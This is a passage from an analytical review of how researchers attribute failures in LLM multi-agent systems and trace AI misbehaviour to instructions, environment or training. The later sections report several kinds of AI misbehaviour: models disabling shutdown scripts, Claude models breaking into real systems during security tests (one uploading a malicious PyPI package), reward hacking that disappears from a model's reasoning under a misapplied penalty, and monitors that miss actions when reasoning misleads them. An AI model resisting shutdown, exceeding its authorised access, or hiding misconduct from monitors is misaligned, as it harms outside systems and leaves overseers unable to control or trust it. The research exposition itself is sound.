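CoLFA outperforms CORRECT, which provides the model with patterns from earlier errors, by four logs out of 184. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, reached 50.0 percent by adding a filter for unusual steps to CORRECT. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports the best step accuracy in its own comparison, on both short and long logs. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different models and may give the judge different information.

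Better models account for part of the progress since 2025. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models with simple prompts. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, found the right step in 52 percent of short logs, but the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 such logs. *BLADE* (2026) compares a new method with seven older approaches on five sets of logs. The new method scored 57.6 percent, while the strongest older approach, reading the whole log at once, scored 52.0 percent.

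Failures in longer runs are much harder to locate. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 logs with an average of 156 steps. CoLFA found the exact step in 22 to 24 percent of the logs, and its answers were on average about 35 steps away from the labeled step. It named the right agent about half the time, which may be enough for a developer who only needs to know which agent's instructions to revise.

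### Choosing what the model reads

CoLFA tries to save the model from reading irrelevant steps. It selects the steps as follows:

1. Keep every step by the agent that acted last.
2. Find the last other agent to act, and keep its steps that passed work or information to the final agent. Trace that information back through the same agent's earlier steps by looking for repeated numbers, names and quoted text.
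3. Add steps in which the remaining agents directly supplied instructions or data to the steps already selected.

CoLFA replaces repeated passages with references to their first appearance, adds a short overview of the whole run, and asks a language model to identify the decisive step. It includes only selected steps from the run. With GLM-5.3-Flash, accuracy on Who&When fell from 46.7 to 42.4 percent when the researchers included every step. However, CoLFA can't identify a step that it left out.

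Zhang and colleagues choose steps by how unusual they are. They train a neural network called a variational autoencoder on successful runs. The network compresses a description of each step and tries to reconstruct it, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the step is unlike those in successful runs. If $Z(v)$ is the error for step $v$, standardised within its run, and $\Delta Z(v)$ is the increase over the step that called it, the score is

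$$R(v) = Z(v) + \alpha \max(0, \Delta Z(v))$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of a sudden increase. A language model then examines the top fifth of steps, together with the steps immediately before and after them in the chain of calls. This filter, called DuoTrace, raised the step accuracy of six methods by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

The filter's top fifth of steps contained the labelled step in 98 percent of short logs and 91 percent of long ones. A fifth of a nine-step log is about two steps, so picking one of them at random should be right about half the time. After filtering, only one of the six methods did clearly better than that on the short logs. Either the language models added little to the filter on short logs, or the 98 percent figure is too high.

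Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual step isn't always a mistake. An agent might try an unusual search that works well, or make a fatal error that looks routine. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a related method that learns from failed runs without step labels. The method uses a language model's attention weights to trace late symptoms back to the original error.

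### Corrections that a model only imagines

Abduct, Act, Predict, a prompting method from 2025, is named after Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual. It has a language model infer why a suspicious action happened, propose a corrected action and predict what would have followed. Unlike a replay, it doesn't run the corrected action, so the only evidence that the correction would have worked is the model's prediction.

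The benefit varies greatly between studies. In Luo and colleagues' test, this prompt raised accuracy from 9.8 to 40.8 percent with one model and from 28.3 to 43.5 percent with another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it with six models in *DCFA*. Its average accuracy on short logs was 21.0 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for reading the whole log at once. It is therefore hard to credit the improvement to counterfactual reasoning in general.

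DCFA combines imagined corrections with a graph of how the steps depend on each other:

1. A language model lists the steps that look wrong and gives a reason for each.
2. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
3. Using the graph, the full log and the correct answer, it proposes a decisive step.
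4. It writes a corrected version of every step. To score step $i$, it predicts the answer the system would give if steps 1 to $i$ were corrected and the rest stayed as recorded.
5. Starting from the proposed step, it follows the arrows in both directions as long as the scores are positive, then chooses among the steps it has collected.

The score in step 4 is the improvement from correcting one more step:

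$$\Delta S_i = S_i - S_{i-1}$$

Here $S_i$ measures how similar in meaning the predicted answer is to the correct one. This resembles a Shapley calculation that uses only one ordering of the steps, the order in which they happened.

As with direct effects, the later steps in the log may not fit the change. For example, if the change makes a web searcher return the right page, a programmer's later message may still say the page is missing. The language model then has to predict the answer from inconsistent text.

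Wang and colleagues report that their method averaged 44.8 percent step accuracy on short logs and 20.7 percent on long ones across six models, outperforming every method they compared it with. Adding the imagined corrections to the graph contributed little, raising accuracy from 30.1 to 32.7 percent in one summary while increasing the running time from 32 to 300 seconds per log. In a later test by Luo and colleagues, DCFA did no better overall than Abduct, Act, Predict with either of two models, and it used more than ten times as many tokens.

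### Training on errors with known causes

Researchers can obtain reliable labels by causing failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark from 2026, takes a successful run, replays its beginning exactly, and then injects an error. This produced 12,326 failures in which the researchers know where the error began. *AgenTracer* also injects errors, and it labels natural failures by replaying them with changes. Its developers trained a small language model on the resulting data, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison the model found the right step in 32.1 percent of the Who&When logs.

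Injected errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier that represents each step by its words and short sequences of letters. The classifier learns from pairs of steps in the same run, one labelled as the error and one not. It then scores every step in a run and picks the highest-scoring one as the error.

They tested the classifier on the text logs from Who&When Pro, the short Who&When logs, and TraceElephant. TraceElephant is a collection of natural failures from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), with more detailed logs than Who&When. The table compares the classifier's step accuracy, in percent, with that of always choosing the last step.

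| Benchmark | Errors | Trained classifier | Always the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Injected | 90.9 | 49.4 |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27.1 | 2.3 |
| Who&When, short logs | Natural | 37.5 | 0.8 |

Nearly half of the injected errors occur in the last step, where natural errors hardly ever occur. The classifier still found 87 percent of the injected errors when Duan and colleagues hid the task description and masked the content words, so it must have relied largely on the form of the text. When they tested it on kinds of agent system it had not trained on, its accuracy fell to 49.0 percent, no better than always choosing the last step.

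The gap between injected and natural errors may also be due to the amount of training data. Duan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each benchmark, and they had 6,257 injected failures but only 218 and 126 natural ones. Still, a high score on injected errors is weak evidence that a method will diagnose the failures engineers meet in practice.

### What a model's activations contain

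Zheng and colleagues asked whether language models fail at this task because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it when answering. They studied seven small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise the labelled error from the model's internal activations at the last token of each step in a log. They took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

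| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest step accuracy among the seven models. The long logs in this study averaged only 29 steps. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 logs, so each log would account for 3.6 percentage points.

Grafting, the third method, changes the model's processing to use the information. Zheng and colleagues found attention heads that tend to attend most to the labelled step, and other heads that strongly influence which step number the model writes. On a new log, the researchers combine the first group's attention to pick a step, then add a signal for that step to the second group's output. This usually beat the best prompt, so the heads' attention carries usable information about the labelled step.

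Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about failures than appears in their answers. But the probes were trained on labelled logs and the prompted models were not, so a probe could succeed by learning which kinds of step the annotators usually blame. Duan and colleagues' classifier used only words and letters and reached 37.5 percent on the short logs, within the range of the probes. The test sets differ, but the comparison suggests that much of what the probes detected may be visible in the text, so detecting it may not require a model that understands why the run failed.

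### What the log leaves out

Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. If a programmer agent uses the wrong file, the log may not show whether the orchestrator named that file or the programmer chose it. Chen and colleagues judged that people could not reliably diagnose at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases from these logs.

TraceElephant contains the agents' inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings from 380 runs of three agent systems; 220 of the runs failed. A language model then searched each failed run for the decisive step, with different parts of the record removed.

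| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without system settings and design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Access to the correct answer also mattered. Without it, step accuracy with the full record was 26 percent. Engineers investigating a real failure may know only that a customer complained, so their accuracy can be lower than in tests that supply the correct answer.

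TraceElephant also includes the systems themselves. When the method could rerun a system from suspected steps to test its guesses, step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, a gain of about seven logs. This small gain may understate how well rerunning finds causes, because Chen and colleagues scored the answers against experts' labels. If a rerun correctly showed that the experts had blamed the wrong step, the method's answer would still be counted as an error.

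### When experts disagree

When two experts first labelled the same TraceElephant run, they sometimes chose different steps. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases and agreed on one answer for each.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 logs from 121 agent systems. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The benchmark keeps their disagreements, which occurred in up to about 60 percent of cases.

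Some disagreements come from different ideas of a good plan. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames them for writing code, while another considers starting with code acceptable. Both may understand the run well, but they compare it with different baseline policies and so answer different causal questions.

MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts marked them, so an engineer can see where to look first. In and colleagues also found that language models sampled several times produced a range of diagnoses that closely matched the experts' reasoning. They argue that models seemed poor at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

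A benchmark that accepts only one label for each failure will reject some reasonable answers. But allowing several guesses makes a match more likely, especially when the benchmark also accepts several answers. Agreement among experts doesn't prove that a diagnosis is correct, because three people who read the same incomplete log can all miss the same cause.

### When there is no single decisive error

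The Who&When definition works well when one mistake ruins a run that would otherwise have succeeded, but less well when mistakes interact. If two mistakes were both necessary for the failure, the definition selects the earlier one, although correcting the later one would be just as effective. If several mistakes were each enough to cause the failure, correcting any one of them would not have prevented it, so no step meets the definition, but the annotators still had to choose one.

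Wang and colleagues extend the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In their example, agents looked for a missing character in a program in Unlambda, an unusual programming language. At step 8, the web searcher returned incomplete definitions. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and at step 12 another agent invented a solution from them. The system answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. DCFA selected step 12 because it estimated that correcting step 8 or 9 would help but would not fully fix the answer.

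This extension doesn't help if the outcome is only success or failure and two mistakes are each enough to cause failure, because the run still fails when only one is corrected. DCFA's own score hides this problem because it is computed by correcting steps in order. Correcting the first mistake changes nothing and correcting the second rescues the run, so the later mistake looks decisive only because it is corrected second.

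Chen and colleagues instead look for the first point at which failure became inevitable, given what each agent was supposed to do. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5, and a second agent whose job is to check facts misses it at step 7. Correcting step 5 would have saved the run, so the Who&When definition selects step 5. Chen and colleagues select step 7, because the system could still have recovered until then. An engineer might want to know about both, since fixing the first agent would reduce the number of invented facts and fixing the second would catch those that remain.

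Some failed runs have a single decisive error, but others appear to have one only because the definition selects one of several causes. For runs with several causes, it would be better to list the steps and note which ones would have to change together to prevent the failure.

### Does matching the experts show causation?

A method that matches the experts' labels predicts which steps experts blame. This is useful if experts are usually right, and it can save an engineer hours of reading. But the labels are judgements about what would have happened if a step had been corrected, and the classifiers and probes match many of them without working out any counterfactual.

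Injected errors provide stronger evidence of causation because the original run succeeded without them. But the steps after the injection are new, so an unrelated mistake among them could have caused the failure. Researchers therefore have to choose between failures with injected errors, whose causes they know fairly well, and natural failures, whose causes they mostly have to judge.

A more direct test would be to correct the step that a method identifies, rerun the system many times and see how often it succeeds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet done this for CoLFA. The test would also need a comparison with repairs at randomly chosen steps, because the *CausalFlow* results suggest that an expert correction at any of many steps can save a run.

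## Tracing a failure to instructions, environment and training

Suppose replays show that a customer-service agent made its mistake at step 6, when it decided to refund $500 that the customer wasn't owed. The company could block that decision, but it also needs to know why the agent made it, or the agent may make similar mistakes. The cause could lie in the agent's instructions, its tools and environment, or its training.

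### Choosing a root cause

Usually, many of the conditions behind an action pass the but-for test. The agent might have refused the refund if its instructions had named a limit, if the reward in training had not depended on customers' ratings, or if the training conversations had contained more refusals. A better model might have refused under the same instructions. The causal model of the run doesn't rank these conditions, since the refund depended on every one of them.

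An investigator who calls the instructions, the environment or the training the root cause is choosing what to change, and different people can change different things. The company that runs the agent can quickly rewrite the instructions, but it can't alter the reward. The developer can alter the reward, and will want to if other companies' agents also give in to angry customers. The company and the developer can therefore name different root causes for the same refund while agreeing on the facts.

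The choice also depends on how many similar failures a repair would prevent, how long it would take, and what new failures it might cause. If the refund tool rejected large amounts, the agent could no longer lose 500 dollars this way, but it would be just as likely to give in, perhaps by sending free products. Retraining might remove that tendency, but it takes longer and could produce an agent that refuses refunds customers are owed.

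### Changing one condition at a time

Before choosing an explanation, we have to find out which conditions made a difference. Two explanations that predict the same action in the recorded situation may predict different actions in an altered one. So we change one condition, keep the rest the same, run the agent many times and see whether the action becomes less common. If we changed several conditions together, we wouldn't know which mattered. But an overdetermined action has more than one sufficient cause and doesn't respond to single changes, so we sometimes have to change two conditions together.

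In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported that some language models sabotaged their own shutdown. While working through a series of maths problems, the models received a message that their machine would shut down, and some disabled the shutdown script and carried on. They might have acquired a drive to preserve themselves, or it might have been unclear which of their two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, took priority.

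Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, tested these explanations in Palisade's environment. The researchers first read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, which suggested that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. They then changed the prompt to make clear that complying with shutdown took priority, and the model stopped resisting. Because the model and the task stayed the same, the ambiguity was a but-for cause of the resistance.

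This result rules out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear instruction, but not a weaker one. Researchers could test for a weaker drive by announcing the shutdown when the model has no task left to finish, because self-preservation would then be its only reason to resist.

One can also accept the experiment but object to calling the prompt the root cause, because a model that removes obstacles to its task unless forbidden will also do so in situations nobody thought to cover in the instructions. The developer should worry about this tendency, even though a company using the model can reasonably fix the prompt.

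Later experiments suggest that unclear wording is only part of the explanation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The strength and clarity of the instruction affected how often models resisted shutdown, but the models differed substantially from each other, which points to their training. They also followed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message, although moving it didn't make its wording less clear.

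### The coin at the end of the level

Training can also leave two explanations open. In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent jumps over obstacles and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the far right. A policy that succeeds there may have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level. Both rules lead to the same actions in every training level, so running the policy on those levels can't show which one it learned. A saliency map that highlighted the coin wouldn't show this either, because the coin also marked the end of the level.

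The researchers then moved the coin. The policy still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its developers intended.

Moving the coin at test time revealed which rule the policy had learned. To find out why it had learned that rule, the researchers placed the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels, and the policy missed it much less often. The coin's fixed position was therefore a cause of the behaviour, and it is a convenient one to choose as the root cause because it is easy to change.

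### Tracing an action to training data

The CoinRun researchers knew which feature of the training levels to change. When researchers have no candidate cause, they can use data attribution to look for one by estimating which training experience led to a behaviour.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, do this for policies trained on a fixed set of recorded runs:

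1. A neural network converts each run into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar runs into clusters.
2. For each cluster, the researchers train a new policy on all the data except that cluster.
3. To explain an action, they look for new policies that would act differently in the same state.
4. If there are several, they choose the cluster whose removal changes the dataset as a whole the least.

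Because the method involves retraining, it yields a but-for claim that the policy would have acted differently without these runs in its training data. In the submarine video game Seaquest, the method traced a move to the left to runs in which the submarine turned to face enemies coming from that side. However, two policies trained on the same data can also choose different actions by chance. Ruling this out would require retraining several times on the full data and checking that the action stays the same.

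It's harder to remove data when a policy generates its own experience, because without an early run it would have behaved differently and collected different runs afterwards. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, therefore examine one round of PPO training at a time. In simplified form, the influence of record $i$ is

$$I_i = \nabla_\theta f(\theta)\cdot \Delta\theta_i$$

Here $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the probability of an action or the expected return, and $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change the record contributed to the policy's parameters $\theta$. A positive value means the record increased $f$.

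The records that most harmed learning tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates, so training discouraged good actions or encouraged bad ones. To check the scores, Hu and colleagues removed the harmful records and repeated the round, which produced a better policy. Doing this in every round also made training more efficient. The check shows that the scores identify harmful records as a group, but it can't confirm the score of any one record. A behavior that forms over hundreds of rounds also may not be traceable to any single round.

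Developers of large language models can also ask which stage of training produced a behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a Gemini model that had only been pretrained on large amounts of text and gave it supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from these two stages, not from later ones such as reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

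Reinforcement learning can cause bad behavior in other cases. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models trained this way learned to exploit flaws in their environments, then applied the same tricks to new tasks.

### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was taking a security test in which it had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

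The misconfiguration was a but-for cause, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test had been isolated as intended. But the models also had many chances to notice where they were and stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Better isolation would not have addressed these, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

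To find out what the models' actions depended on, Anthropic's researchers edited three of the transcripts and let the models continue many times from chosen points. This uses the replay method for language-model agents but also changes the evidence the model sees. The table shows how often each model still engaged with outside systems.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Still engaged |
|---|---|---|
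| Claude Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| | Direct statement that the host was real | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | Record showing an established company | 67% |
| | Notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | Real company's name replaced with an invented one | 100% |
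| | Inserted thought that the situation was real | 0% |

The measures differ slightly. For Mythos 5, the last figure covers only the route the model had originally planned, and in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative. For the internal model, the figures measure how often it failed to back off within ten actions.

The same kind of harmful act had different explanations. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real therefore had no effect, but evidence that access was forbidden nearly stopped the attacks. In most of the remaining 23 percent, the model only read pages or data.

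Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most people install Python software from, and 15 outside systems installed it. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before.

The internal model's transcript seems reassuring, because the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when the researchers replayed that moment, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of continuations. Its stopping was probably lucky, which nobody could have learned from the one transcript. (If each later decision were a fresh chance to stop, it might still have stopped eventually, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are independent in this way.)

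The test had also become impossible, because the internal model's target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours. When the researchers added an approved way to give up, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. So the lack of such an option was another but-for cause, which test designers can easily fix. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

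These replays begin partway through a run, so the model's context includes its own earlier misconduct, which greatly affects what it does next. When the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope just before Mythos 5's next action, it stopped 90 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when they inserted the reminder three turns earlier. In longer continuations, another Claude model also had to invent the tools' responses, which may have made them less realistic.

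#### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic did not find a single root cause for what it calls biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. One clue came from training records, which showed that in about 0.025 percent of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the website or application was simulated. Many of these episodes were computer tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable.

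In those episodes, the model was right that it was in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that extensive practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they're unsure. This remains a hypothesis because it is based on reading the records. The behaviour became less common as training went on, which is evidence against the idea that training consistently rewarded it.

The researchers also took a copy of the model from midway through its reinforcement learning and trained it with more tasks that teach it to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that reward only accepting failure. They then scored biased reasoning in simulated tests on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The copy averaged about 2.8 after this training, compared with 5.2 before it and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

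Anthropic had trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 on some of these tasks, but released a version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. Comparing the two versions can't establish this, because the released one also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions. The later experiment is better evidence that such tasks reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model trained on them would have left PyPI alone.

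Another experiment tested whether rewarding shortcuts could lead a model to attack. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged it to exploit flaws in its tasks, then placed it in a simplified simulation of a different company's security incident. The model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Such training can therefore cause this kind of behaviour, but the experiment does not show whether it did so in the real incidents. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate those incidents.

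### A penalty on the wrong text

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training mistake at Google. Developers meant to penalise a model for reward hacking, which means earning reward through shortcuts that don't do the task as intended, but the penalty accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. To estimate the effect of training on the reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

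Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the 26 percent increase applies to the hacks themselves, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

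Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the conclusion that the penalty taught the model to mention hacks less, although the evidence is only one run of each kind. The quoted comparison doesn't cover the 26 percent rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway. Developers can fix the problem simply by hiding the reasoning from whatever calculates the penalty.

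### What a model's stated reasoning is worth

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real targets they attacked were simulated. This diagnosis relied heavily on what the models had written. In September the company revised it and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on that evidence alone.

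Several tests undermined the July account. When the researchers showed Mythos 5 each tool result from its run separately, it judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, it had clearly made that judgment for only 1 percent of its actions. It also admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when the researchers told it that its answer was a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

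Questioning a model afterwards is also problematic, because its answer depends on the question. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system. When asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The second answer is correct, but it doesn't necessarily reflect what the model assumed during the attack.

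Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activations into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, one of these tools indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent explanations.

We can test a stated reason like any other suspected cause, by changing it and seeing whether the action changes. The internal model always backed off when the researchers inserted a thought into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never did when the inserted thought was that the internet was simulated. What the model wrote about its surroundings therefore influenced what it did. Even a neutral inserted thought raised the rate of backing off from 5.5 to 14 percent, so the comparison needs a neutral thought as a control. Mythos 5's remarks that its target might be real became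 far more common without any change in its behaviour, so they had no comparable influence.

Misleading reasoning can also mislead automated monitors that read it. A language-model monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could see only the instructions, actions and results. But hiding the reasoning would have made monitoring worse for the internal model, because the same monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm it caused.

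Anthropic's researchers still trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than replays or internal measurements, because they have the most experience interpreting that kind of evidence. That is a sensible reason to start with the written reasoning, but it may still be wrong. An unprompted admission deserves more weight than a denial, because the known training problems favored omission. Mythos 5's bias towards finishing its task and Google's misapplied penalty each encouraged a model to leave misconduct out of its reasoning, but neither would have led it to report misconduct that hadn't happened.
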